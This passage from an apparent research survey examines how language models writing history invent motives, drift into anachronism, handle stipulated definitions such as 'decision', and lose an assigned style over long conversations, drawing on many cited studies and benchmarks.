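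In one game, ChatGPT stressed the influence of right-wing ideology on Nelböck. The researchers then asked Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, to judge the transcript's historical accuracy. Grok replied that Nelböck was "deranged" and that his motives were "personal and psychological, not directly political". Mistral, a French model, raised similar doubts.

The record supports part of this correction. Nelböck believed that Schlick was having an affair with a woman Nelböck was attracted to. He had spoken of shooting Schlick as early as 1931 and had spent time in a psychiatric clinic with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. At his trial he said he had killed Schlick for promoting a "treacherous Jewish philosophy", probably to win leniency from a sympathetic judge. But in 1968 the philosopher Eckehart Köhler argued that Schlick's political opponents had exploited Nelböck's instability and driven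 him to murder, and historians still debate the question. Jahrmann and colleagues conclude that models acting as critics follow a fact-checking ideal, under which history is supposed to present the past as it actually was, without interpretation.

Grok's answer falls slightly short of that ideal. "Deranged" is an interpretation, and "not directly political" is a choice between two motives. An account under R2 would report only the threat, the diagnosis and the speech in court, and say who recorded each. So a model can sound strict about facts without being behaviorist. A historian who asks a second model to check chapter nine may get a confident correction that replaces one unsourced motive with another. There is little evidence for this, only one transcript and two critics, and the prompt had asked for causes of the murder.

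Summaries seem to go wrong in the opposite direction, by leaving out emotion. ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can't Handle Holocaust Stories* reports that the Cornell historian Jan Burzlaff gave ChatGPT five testimonies that Holocaust survivors recorded in 1995 in La Paz, Krakow and Connecticut. One survivor, Luisa D., fled into the Polish forests in 1942 at the age of seven. When she was desperately thirsty, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and spread the blood on the child's lips. ChatGPT's summary left this out. Another survivor, Samuel W., recalled taking 25 lashes without a groan and hearing a German officer praise him for it. ChatGPT processed the facts, but Burzlaff thinks it missed what was strange about them. He also complains that it ignored the survivors' emotional suffering. His students, however, liked how efficiently it sorted the testimonies into themes such as "childhood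 in hiding".

ChatGPT's summary kept the themes and left out feelings, as a behaviorist would, but it also left out the mother's cut finger. R1 requires an account of what people did, and the cut finger is a witnessed act, the kind of detail that a behaviorist account depends on. In the bank-run book, the same habit would remove the baker's words to the constable and add a heading such as "Panic and loss of trust".

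The fault that appears probably depends on the task, since a summary has to shorten its material, while a scene or a character has to be filled out. In *Listening after the end* (2025), Burzlaff describes the second fault in a chatbot that speaks as Anne Frank, whose replies he calls "often emotionally attuned". None of these tests measures how many motives a model adds when it turns minutes that record no motives into a chapter. R2 was written to prevent this habit, which has the least direct evidence of the three in historical prose.

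### The textbook voice

A model's default narrative habits also depend on the software around it. Werner (2026), in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, put the same five prompts from a Polish school textbook to four set-ups: plain ChatGPT, ChatGPT instructed to act as an analytical researcher, Google's NotebookLM working from the textbook, and an agent system with access to the same material. The two set-ups that drew on the textbook tended to sound like a textbook, with more of the signposting that teachers use. ChatGPT with the researcher persona argued more about the question and more often judged explicitly by stated criteria.

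It was a pilot study, but it suggests that if a historian uploads the minutes along with a lively centenary history of the bank, the model may adopt the centenary history's voice and its habit of attributing motives. The default may also vary with the tool, so the same historian could see one default in a chat window and another in a tool that searches documents.

Werner also found that a text could look well grounded in its source and still contain one wrong fact on which the rest depended. In the bank's case, the hour of the notice is such a fact. If a chapter puts the notice at one o'clock instead of eleven, the queue grows at noon, before its supposed cause, but the prose reads just as smoothly.

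Finn and Khosrowi (2025), in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, argue that assistants that answer questions from an archive, and the way their makers market them, can hide how history is produced. Users may forget that archives have gaps, that somebody produced each document for a purpose, and that getting from sources to an account takes work. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, but it fits chapter nine well. If the historian asks such a tool why the directors closed the bank, it should answer that the minutes don't give a reason, but a tool sold on its ability to answer questions may offer one anyway.

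### Speaking from inside the past

In the experiments closest to R4, researchers ask models to write as someone in the past would have, and the results have changed a great deal in two years.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, trained to estimate publication dates, dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century. The researchers measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of dates have the same distribution. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example passage and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006, although its prose made less sense.

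Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. About 200 period passages and $29.50 were enough to make GPT-4o-mini much more convincing. Expert readers who were asked to pick the one genuine passage from a set with three imitations chose it 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's version 30 percent, and GPT-4o's 10 percent.

The most telling result for R4 appears in a side remark. Depending on the model, up to a fifth of the outputs contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by the thing not yet known. Such a disclaimer is an attempt to follow R4 that breaks it. A bank-run chapter with the same fault would say that on Tuesday nobody in the queue yet knew the bank would close.

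GPT-4o is now old, and newer models do far better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a description of who is supposed to be answering, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. The hardest questions ask for a short passage or a line of dialogue, and a judge model compares the answer with genuine period text and plausible wrong answers. Genuine answers average 90 on this scale. A separate date-fidelity score measures how closely the style matches the target year, with 100 meaning as close as genuine prose.

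| Model | Writing in context | Date fidelity | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 19.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.9 | 76.7 | 98.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.6 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 71.4 | 99.3 | 96.1 |

Claude is missing because Claude models did the judging. The last column includes 62 questions that test whether a model declines to answer when the answer was unknown at the time, which is close to R4. The high totals suggest that current models handle most of these, but the totals also include ordinary questions of fact and inference.

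GPT-6-Astra can match a period's style almost perfectly, but it scores well below genuine text on what a particular person would have written. Underwood and colleagues find that the newest models exaggerate whatever makes the past look different from the present. Characters in nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women are too pious. This is a subtler form of hindsight than mentioning Friday's closure too early, because a depositor of the time would not have found her own piety remarkable enough to dwell on.

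The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 deliberately mismatched descriptions of the speaker, and its score for writing in context fell from 68.0 to 54.3. So the model uses the vantage point it is given, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to set one by instruction. But 54.3 is still high for answers written from the wrong vantage point, so a good part of the score must come from general familiarity with old prose.

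Under R4, the bank's historian wants modern prose that uses no knowledge of events after Tuesday, not an imitation of a writer of 1884. A chapter's period style therefore doesn't determine whether it keeps R4. The point about period style that carries over best concerns causal words. An 1888 medical textbook names "the real cause" of blood flow, where a present-day model writes of its "primary driver". Unlike the older phrase, the modern one leaves room for other causes. If the model rewrites a director's remark about the "real cause" of the trouble in this way, it changes his claim without adding any fact from the future.

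Later knowledge can also affect how a model reads a source. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), six models read old German, French and Latin records from Central Europe and rated the climate they described on a seven-point scale. The models judged the past to be warmer than it was, and the bias changed with the century of the record. But the century accounted for only 1 to 5 percent of the variation in error. The ratings were off by 1.3 to 1.9 points on average, mostly for other reasons. Ordinary misreading would do more harm to the bank-run book than this kind of hindsight.

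### Human writers do it too

Nearly every habit listed here has a human precedent. Rettberg and Wigers point out that Hallmark films had very similar plots long before anyone generated plots by machine. Presner's laboratory acknowledges that *Schindler's List* also gave audiences a feeling of what atrocity might have been like. Ramsay Muir used the word "naturally" to give George III a motive. On this view, a model that writes about terrified depositors is only following the conventions of popular history, so the historian's objection is to the genre.

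That account of where the habits come from is largely right, but models can exaggerate what they copy. A study of children's stories written by six models, described in ScienceAlert's *Virtually absent*, found male animal characters in 9,673 stories and female ones in 513, a ratio of nearly 19 to 1. In 300 popular children's books, the ratio was 2 to 1. The researchers suspect that the companies' attempts to avoid gender bias by using neutral pronouns made the imbalance worse. If something similar happens with plots or motives, a model's default would be a distorted version of popular history that a historian could not predict by reading popular histories.

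Direct comparisons of historical writing are few and informal. Students at the University of Amsterdam, in *Prompting the Past* (2025), concluded with their teacher that books by trained historians were "incomparably more valuable" than histories written by AI, citing their originality, explanatory power and accurate references. The students knew which texts were written by AI, and they compared them with the work of professionals. Heppler (2025), in *Generative AI and the Work of History*, reports a fellow panelist's more favourable view that the newest models can draft an essay on the state of research into American environmentalism in about fifteen minutes, and that it might pass as graduate work. Heppler still doubts that they can suggest new ways of thinking about sources. An essay about other historians' arguments also gives a model little occasion to invent feelings for people in the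 past.

There is still no comparison in which a model and a popular historian write from the same minutes and a reader counts the unsourced motives in each text. Until there is one, the historian on this project can test how this model handles this material. Before relying on the framework, they could open a fresh chat, paste in the minutes for one day, ask for a chapter without mentioning R1 to R4, and repeat the request several times. The faults that recur across those drafts are the ones to look for in chapter nine.

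## Do models apply a stipulated definition or the usual meaning?

R3 requires the model to tell each decision as steps, but it doesn't define "decision". In ordinary English, a director can make a decision without telling anyone. The historian has only records to go on, so suppose they state in the first message that "decision" in this book means a vote or an order recorded, with its date, in the bank's own records. This is a stipulative definition, which a writer sets for one piece of work whatever the word means elsewhere. The historian would soon need several more for words in R1 to R4, such as "refused" and "run". If the model uses the ordinary sense of "decision" in its very first reply, the length of the conversation cannot be the cause.

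### A familiar word with a special sense

Political scientists have studied this problem closely because they often classify thousands of news reports with a codebook, a set of written definitions for labeling texts. They distinguish a background concept, the loose range of meanings most people give a word like "protest", from a systematized construct, the precise version that one project adopts. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the definitions of "protest" in four codebooks. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by the protesters, another includes riots, and a third counts online protests. None of these definitions is mistaken, but a report that "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" describes a protest under some of them and not under others.

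Human coders given a vague codebook tend to ask questions, such as whether labor strikes count. A model can return a plausible label without asking, which Halterman and Keith call failing silently. A historian who forgets to define "decision" may never find out that a definition was needed.

A model may also fall back on the background concept even when the full definition is in its prompt. Halterman and Keith (2024) tested this in *Codebook LLMs* on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. These were small models even in 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Most of the tests used a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. When the researchers quoted a definition from the codebook and asked which label it belonged to, three of the four models usually answered correctly, so they could find the definition in the prompt.

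The two models that went on to the harder tests, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, applied the definitions much less well. Both did worse when the researchers replaced the category names with "LABEL_1" and so on, and when they swapped the names around. In another test, the researchers added a note to a category excluding any document that discussed an elephant, and added "And we also support elephants" to the document. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both additions are present, but both models performed poorly. In one comparison, Mistral-7B classified texts better when given only the category names than when given the definitions too.

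When labelling party manifestos, Mistral-7B classed a sentence in favour of more money for education as support for welfare, although the codebook's entry for welfare explicitly excludes education. This is the mistake most like the historian's problem, because many people would count schools as part of the welfare state, just as many would count a silent change of mind as a decision.

Newer models look much better when researchers compare them with people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and wrote a codebook for it. The three, all doctoral students, then labelled 100 texts per study, as did 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the models and students tended to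 disagree about the same texts. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among the students and between students and capable models, so these models evidently respond to a codebook's wording.

Agreement still doesn't show whether a model used the stipulated definition or the usual meaning, because both give the same label for most texts. A model that ignored the historian's definition would also call Friday's recorded vote a decision.

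*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) shows how accuracy can hide this. Its codebook records what one party does to another and distinguishes stages of the same act. Announcing a hunger strike is a threat, staging it is a protest, and ending it after negotiations is a concession. The researchers scored four small open models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a category's texts that a model finds with the share of its choices that are right. The average F1 rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.633 with definitions, examples and rules for hard cases. But when the researchers reversed the order of the entries, 21 percent of the answers changed, while overall accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625.

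### Definitions under the wrong labels

To find out whether a model follows a definition or its label, a researcher has to set up cases where the two lead to different answers. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* with three codebooks, covering protests in the United States, violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. They rearranged the definitions in each codebook so that every one appeared under another definition's label. The definition of a rally, for example, might appear under the label "march". Given a report of a rally, a model that applies the definitions would then answer "march", while a model that goes by the labels would answer "rally".

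They tried ten rearrangements on 1,000 documents per codebook. Mistral-7B gave these answers, in percent:

| Codebook | Label now attached to the definition | Original label | Some other label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11 | 56 | 32 | 1 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 13 | 21 | 65 | 1 |
| Party manifestos | 3 | 30 | 58 | 9 |

Random guessing among the eight protest labels would match the reassigned definition 12.5 percent of the time, so Mistral-7B did no better than chance. On the Pakistan codebook, however, most of its answers matched neither the definition nor the original label, so only some of its errors can be explained by the label's usual meaning.

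A larger model did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with 200 documents per codebook and one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B followed the reassigned definition for about a quarter of the protest and violence reports and for none of the manifestos, where it kept the original label half the time. Further training on human-labelled texts didn't solve it either. For two small models on three codebooks, this training increased use of the original label in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points, and reliably increased use of the reassigned definitions in only one, by 2 points. Accuracy under the ordinary codebook improved in all six.

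Worked examples had a far stronger effect than definitions. The researchers put 8 to 20 labelled texts into each prompt, selected for their similarity to the text being classified. Mistral-7B's average F1 for the new label assignment was 0.021 to 0.025 when every definition had a new label but the examples kept their old ones, and 0.485 to 0.704 when the examples had the new labels too. The model may have been copying labels from similar examples without relying on the definitions any more than before. With the original labels, a simple program that chose the most common label among the examples achieved 74 to 93 percent of the improvement that examples brought on the two codebooks where they helped most.

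This suggests that if the historian defines "decision" for the bank-run book and then pastes in a sample chapter that uses the word loosely, the model may follow the chapter's usage instead of the definition.

The rearranged codebooks are arguably unfair, because a codebook that describes a rally and calls it a march looks like a printing error, and a human assistant might well correct it or ask. Mishra and colleagues present the rearrangement as a diagnostic test, and nobody would use such a codebook in practice. When He and colleagues also swapped labels, the F1 scores were only 0.06 to 0.19, but their prompts still contained some of the original names, so the models faced contradictory instructions. The historian's definition only narrows the ordinary sense of "decision", so these scores probably exaggerate how often a model would ignore it.

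*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested a more natural conflict, using the different definitions of "toxic" language that websites apply. A gaming platform may include any disruptive behaviour, while another site counts only attacks on protected groups. Nine models adjusted in the right direction when the definition changed, marking fewer messages under most of the narrower definitions and more under the broader ones. But when a model had misjudged a message without a definition, adding definitions or examples corrected the mistake only 35 percent of the time. The models also reported about the same confidence whether or not the definition suited the data, so their confidence could not be used to detect a mismatch.

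The researchers also asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, then measured how closely the answer resembled each dataset's definition. On the same dataset, models whose own explanation was closer to the definition tended to classify more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) found that models often relied on their own understanding in general tasks, and that explicit definitions helped more in specialised ones. "Decision" is a general word, so models may rely on their own understanding of it too.

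### Redefining one word

Codebooks mix many definitions with long documents, but other researchers have isolated the problem by changing the meaning of a single word or symbol. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) presents 30 short tasks in logic and circuit design, some of which redefine a standard operator. In ordinary Boolean algebra, where every variable is true or false, *AB* means "A and B" and *A + B* means "A or B". One task redefined *AB* as *A + B* and required the models to simplify *AB + A′B*, where *A′* is "not A". Under the new rule, the expression becomes *A + B + A′ + B*, which is always true. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro used the ordinary rule and answered *B*.

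Claude Haiku 4.5 got that task right but failed another, which defined a NAND gate as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. It rejected the definition and used the standard one. That is still an error, but it is less harmful than a silent departure because a user can see it and object. Overall, the models got 80 to 90 percent of the tasks right. On the redefinitions, they scored 86, 86 and 71 percent, which is one or two misses each. These misses can show that capable models make this error in elementary problems, but they are very little evidence of how often.

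The usual meaning can also affect a model that gives the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapted the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. In one prompt a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to supply a word related to "doctor". "Forest" is now the right answer, and "hospital" is the tempting one. A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class". For each prompt, Wang calculated

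*S* = log *P*(forest) − log *P*(hospital),

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each answer. The interference is *S* in the control minus *S* with "doctor". For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, *S* was 16.78 with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.75. In plain terms, "forest" went from roughly 19 million times as likely as "hospital" to about 3,000 times as likely. The model would still have preferred "forest", so a test that only marked answers right or wrong would have missed the effect.

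All 11 models showed interference on average. In three of the four kinds of redefinition, all except defining a word as its opposite, interference was greater when the model had a stronger initial preference for the usual associate. The models were small (at most 9 billion parameters), and Wang compared probabilities in short prompts rather than asking for free writing. A word's usual associations have many more opportunities to influence a sentence in a chapter, but this experiment can't show how often they would.

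Ordinary sentences near a redefinition can undo it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, using 870 ordered pairs drawn from 30 words. In their example, if "letter" means "mouse", the model should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". The redefinition raised the average probability of the newly correct word from 0 to 59 percent and lowered that of the usual word from 18 to 2 percent.

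The researchers then inserted one sentence between the instruction and the test, without saying that it had anything to do with the definition. An ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs made the model prefer "mouse" again, although the same sentence had almost no effect when there was no redefinition. A sentence that used the redefined word in its old sense weakened the redefinition but didn't overturn it, and one that used the new sense changed little. The study tested one model on an artificial task, and it measured which word the model produced, which may differ from how the model understood the word. Still, a historian will paste in hundreds of ordinary sentences from historical sources after giving the definitions.

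### Following a definition too readily

The strongest contrary evidence comes from translation. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave new meanings to 150 Mandarin nouns, such as "apple" for the word for "programmer", and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them into English. The models used the supplied meaning in 75 percent of their translations.

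Some prompts included an instruction to use existing knowledge of Mandarin and ignore any newly created rule, followed by the new meaning. The models still used the supplied meaning in 60 percent of those translations, and seven of the nine used it more than half the time. Few users would write such a prompt, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models stick to the usual meaning.

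The models mostly used the supplied meaning even when the usual one also fitted the sentence. The researchers tested this because "the programmers are ripe" makes better sense if "programmers" means "apples", so the models might only have been choosing the meaning that fitted. In the test, each new meaning came from the same category as the old one, such as one fruit for another, so that both fitted. Use of the supplied meaning rose slightly, to 80 percent.

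The wording and placement of the definition affected how often models used it. Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered use of the supplied meaning from 75 to 57 percent. Presenting the definition as a plain dictionary entry worked better than presenting it as the rule of a language game (82 versus 72 percent). Wang also found less interference with a glossary than with a game. Repeating the definition up to five times in the same place didn't help, but putting one copy before the task and another after the sentence raised use of the supplied meaning to 87 percent.

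Reasoning before answering had opposite effects on different models. When told to ignore the supplied meaning, GPT-5.5 used it in 29 percent of cases without reasoning and in none with reasoning. With reasoning, it still used the meaning almost every time under the other prompts. Two Qwen models, with reasoning, used the supplied meaning in nearly every translation, even when the prompt told them to ignore it. A model can therefore use supplied definitions at a high rate without following instructions about them.

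### "Decision" in the bank-run book

The rates at which models used the supplied meaning range from zero to nearly 100 percent, and much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. The translation prompt contains the word that the model has to print, "apple". In the rearranged codebooks, the model has to compare a text with many descriptions and then print a name that usually means something else. The historian's definition gives the model no new word to copy, but restricts the events to which it may apply a familiar word.

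Suppose a guest's letter describes the directors dining together on Wednesday, and the minutes record that at four on Friday they voted to close. Under the stipulated definition, the directors decided on Friday. A model using the usual meaning of "decision" might write, "The directors came to their decision over dinner on Wednesday."

The outcome depends partly on how strongly a word is associated with its usual meaning. "Decision" is a common word, firmly linked to making up one's mind. In the translation study, models used the supplied meaning for 71 percent of the most frequent nouns and 79 percent of the rarest, so the word's frequency puts the historian at a slight disadvantage. But the historian's definition is close to the ordinary meaning, and Casanova and colleagues' results suggest that this should help. The closeness also makes errors harder to notice, because nearly every sentence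 about a recorded vote fits both senses.

The historian could avoid the competition between the stipulated and usual meanings by coining a term such as "minuted act". Mishra and colleagues tried something similar after swapping the definitions of two protest labels but leaving the old labels on the worked examples. Replacing the familiar names with neutral ones raised Mistral-7B's F1 for the swapped definitions from 0.22 to 0.48, but made little difference on the other two codebooks. A neutral term may also reduce accuracy where the familiar word would have led the model to the right answer, as it did in Halterman and Keith's 2024 tests.

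The surrounding text also matters. Models used the supplied meaning in 86 percent of translations when the sentence supported it and in 64 percent when the sentence supported the old one. Friday's chapter is full of motions and seconders, so the defined sense of "decision" fits easily. Wednesday's has wine, lowered voices and a worried host, which suit the ordinary sense. If the guest's letter says that the directors' "decision was plain from their faces", the model reads the ordinary sense just before it writes. A breach is therefore more likely in Wednesday's chapter, where the definition allows the word only in quotations.

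The effect of model size is less predictable. The translation study compared two sizes of model in four families, and in each family the larger model used the supplied meaning more often. But Casanova and colleagues found that a model with 24 billion parameters corrected its mistakes more readily than one with 70 billion. If the historian asked on which day the directors made their decision, by the book's definition, a current large model would probably answer correctly. None of these experiments tests whether it would keep to that definition while writing eight pages about Wednesday.

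A model that does keep to the stipulated definition can make the opposite mistake and apply it where the user wants the usual meaning. In the last chapter, the historian may want to discuss why people kept their savings in the bank for so long, and write, "Here, use 'decision' in the ordinary sense." The old definition is still in the conversation, so a model that follows it too readily could report that the depositors made no decisions.

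## How far do models drift over a long conversation, and towards what?

Most tests of stipulated definitions involve only one reply. The historian needs the model to still use "decision" in its defined sense in week five, after a hundred or more messages about queues and minutes, and to still follow R1 to R4. A model that gets chapter one right could still follow the rules a little less closely with each request.

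A researcher can measure how far a model has drifted by counting its breaches of the rules at turn 5 and again at turn 50. To find what it is drifting towards, the researcher also has to know what the model would have written at the same point if nobody had set any rules.

### A cold persona for 100 turns

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, made that comparison over conversations of 100 turns. Their "cold" persona is the closest anyone has tested to a behaviorist register at this length. In the system prompt, they instructed the model to act like a machine, show no empathy and stay strictly formal. They also asked for a "procedural and protocol-driven" style, but by this they meant giving the user lists of actions, which is not what R3 requires.

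DeepSeek-V3 wrote the user's side of 100 conversations, 25 each about entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. The researchers then sent the same messages to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash under three conditions: with no added prompt, with the cold prompt, and with a prompt asking for sarcasm. A judge model scored each of the 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including empathic language and anthropomorphism (how humanlike the reply seemed).

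Because the user's messages never varied, every cold reply has a counterpart, the default reply to the same message in the same script. The distance to default is the absolute difference between their scores:

*D* = |*Y*(cold) − *Y*(default)|

If the default reply to message 40 scores 5 for empathic language and the cold reply scores 2, the distance is 3. Reani and colleagues averaged the distances for empathic language and anthropomorphism for the cold persona, and those for harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication for the sarcastic persona.

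GPT-4o-mini's cold replies were an average of 2.61 points from the default over the first 33 turns and 2.12 points from it in the late turns. The distance shrank by about a fifth, so the cold style weakened only partly.

| Model | Persona | Early distance | Late distance | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Cold | 2.71 | 1.96 | 72% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Cold | 2.97 | 2.51 | 85% |
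| GPT-4o-mini | Cold | 2.61 | 2.12 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 | 39% |

Two of the models lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. How well a style lasts therefore depends on both the model and the style, and a historian can't assume that a model which held one framework will hold the next. (Whether developers are right to build in defaults that reassert themselves like this is a separate question.)

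### A default that also moves

The cold persona's drift back towards the default explains only part of the fall in distance between them. Over 100 turns, the scores of GPT-4o-mini's cold replies rose by 0.63 points for empathic language and 0.41 for anthropomorphism, an average of 0.52, while a straight line fitted to the distance fell by 0.73. If the cold replies nearly always scored below the default ones, as the large distance between them implies, the default replies must have become about 0.2 points cooler. The same arithmetic gives about 0.3 points for each of the other two models.

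So the two sets of replies moved towards each other, and the same could happen in a history. After weeks of pasted minutes, a model with no framework might write more drily than it did on the first day. The distance between its chapters and those written under R1 to R4 would then shrink, even if the latter never broke a rule. Distance to default is useful for checking whether a framework still makes a difference, but it can't replace counting breaches.

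A straight line also can't show whether the decline was slowing by turn 100. If it continued at the same rate, GPT-4o-mini's cold persona would need roughly another 270 turns to become indistinguishable from the default, and nobody has run the test for that long.

The subject of the conversation also mattered. The cold persona's distance fell by 1.29 points in conversations about mental health, 0.92 in medicine, and about 0.6 in both finance and entertainment. The scripted users in the mental health conversations describe personal distress, and most people would expect a warm reply. The historian's messages are more like the finance ones, though they will describe a lot of other people's distress when they reach the bank runs.

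### What the cold persona can't show

The cold prompt governed how the model spoke to the user, while R2 governs what a chapter may say about the dead. As with any persona, a model can keep its manner of speaking while breaking the framework, or follow the framework while losing that manner.

An average also hides the kind of failure that would hurt the book most. A persona can become a fifth less cold and still be recognisably cold, but a chapter fails if a fifth of its feelings have no source.

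The measurements also have weaknesses. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. The software used a sliding window, which drops older messages as a conversation grows, so late replies may have drifted partly because the model's cold early replies were no longer in context. Current models could keep all 100 turns in context.

The scores for anthropomorphism are the least reliable. Five people rated a sample of replies, and their agreement on this quality, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge model's scores differed from the human average by about 2 points, several times the size of the drift in anthropomorphism. The scores for empathic language are much more reliable, with an alpha of 0.94 and a typical error of 0.4 points, and they rose in all three models.

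A subtler problem is that the judge didn't score early and late replies by exactly the same standard. For each reply, it was given three examples with human ratings, selected to match the reply's persona, subject and phase of the conversation. The researchers had 36 rated examples for 36 such combinations, so only one example matched each combination exactly. If the example of the cold persona discussing finance late in a conversation happened to be warm, it could have raised the scores of all the cold persona's late replies about finance. This probably doesn't account for the whole trend.

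### Humanlike behaviour in shorter conversations

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Google DeepMind, examined the warmth itself, without asking the model to suppress it. A model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024. The study measured 14 behaviours, using three judge models to identify those such as empathy and claims to have feelings or a body, and a simple count for first-person pronouns.

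For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns two to five. This does not show that the behaviours became more frequent, because the same pattern could easily occur without drift. If a behaviour had a constant 10 percent chance of appearing in each of five replies, its first appearance would come after turn one in 76 percent of the conversations where it appeared at all, because four of the five turns come later. The finding is still a good reason not to test models on single replies, and it also matters to a historian who approves a framework after one good paragraph.

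Ibrahim and colleagues also found that when a reply contained one of these behaviours, the next reply was more likely to contain one too, especially for rarer kinds such as claims to have feelings. They suggest that a rare behaviour may set a pattern for the conversation. Some conversations may also have simply invited such behaviour throughout. If the first explanation is right, an unsourced "terrified" that the historian lets pass in chapter three makes another more likely in chapter four.

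*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, four of them released in September 2026. The researchers took messages from real chats, rewrote some of them, and checked the models' replies for faults such as flattery, expressions of emotion and invented personal experiences. They then ran 16 models on 229 longer conversations of two to five turns. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8 percent of checks on opening messages and 20.1 percent in the longer conversations, while GPT-6-Astra failed 19.2 and 24.0 percent.

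These rises are weak evidence of drift. In the longer conversations, a model failed a check if any of its replies had the fault, so it had more chances to fail. The researchers also selected conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one was not. Nobody had asked the models for a particular style, so the test measures their default style and can't show a model abandoning an agreement.

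*EUDAIMONIA* does show how much a default can change between releases. Grok-3 failed 67.3 percent of the checks on opening messages, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest failure rate of all. The Claude Opus models changed little between February and September 2026, from 30.8 to 28.6 percent. If the developer replaces the model halfway through the six-week bank-run project, the historian may see a change of style that looks like drift but is unrelated to the conversation's length. Results on opening messages can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth on them but 14th out of 16 in the longer conversations, mainly because of flattery and imitation of casual human speech.

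### Rules that a program can check

A program can check whether a model follows a plain rule, so nobody has to rely on a judge's sense of warmth. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) built a test called VerIFY from 28 such rules, including "Respond in three sentences" and "Never use the letter 'y'". They gave the rule in a user message, as the historian does, and did not test system prompts. They then filled the conversation with 9, 24 or 49 question-and-answer pairs or snippets of everyday dialogue, and checked the model's reply to one final question. Some of the final questions made the rule awkward to follow. For example, a model that must never use the word "green" might have to name the colour of grass.

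The researchers took the earlier answers from existing collections rather than having the model write them, and either left them alone, edited all of them to follow the rule, or edited all of them to break it. Whether the earlier answers followed the rule affected compliance more than where the rule appeared. When they did, the four open models (from the Gemma and Llama families) were much more likely to follow it too. Two small models did so about as well even when the rule appeared nowhere in the conversation, evidently by copying the pattern. When the earlier answers broke the rule, compliance was low. Whether the examples were good or bad mattered more in longer conversations.

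In a further test, every earlier reply followed the rule except one, five turns before the end. The table gives the percentage of final replies that followed the rule for Gemma2 27B, the larger of two models reported in detail. For the reminder, the researchers repeated the rule in the next message whenever they detected a breach.

| Length of conversation | Style rules | Style rules with reminder | Security and alignment rules | Security and alignment rules with reminder |
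|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 84 | 86 | 65 | 73 |
| 25 turns | 9 | 90 | 55 | 67 |
| 50 turns | 2 | 88 | 58 | 67 |

After 25 turns, a single bad example made the model almost stop following style rules. The 50-turn conversations averaged only about 4,700 tokens, less than half a chapter of the bank-run book. The smaller Gemma 7B's overall compliance stayed between 55 and 58 percent at every conversation length, so the collapse doesn't happen in every model. All of these models are several generations old.

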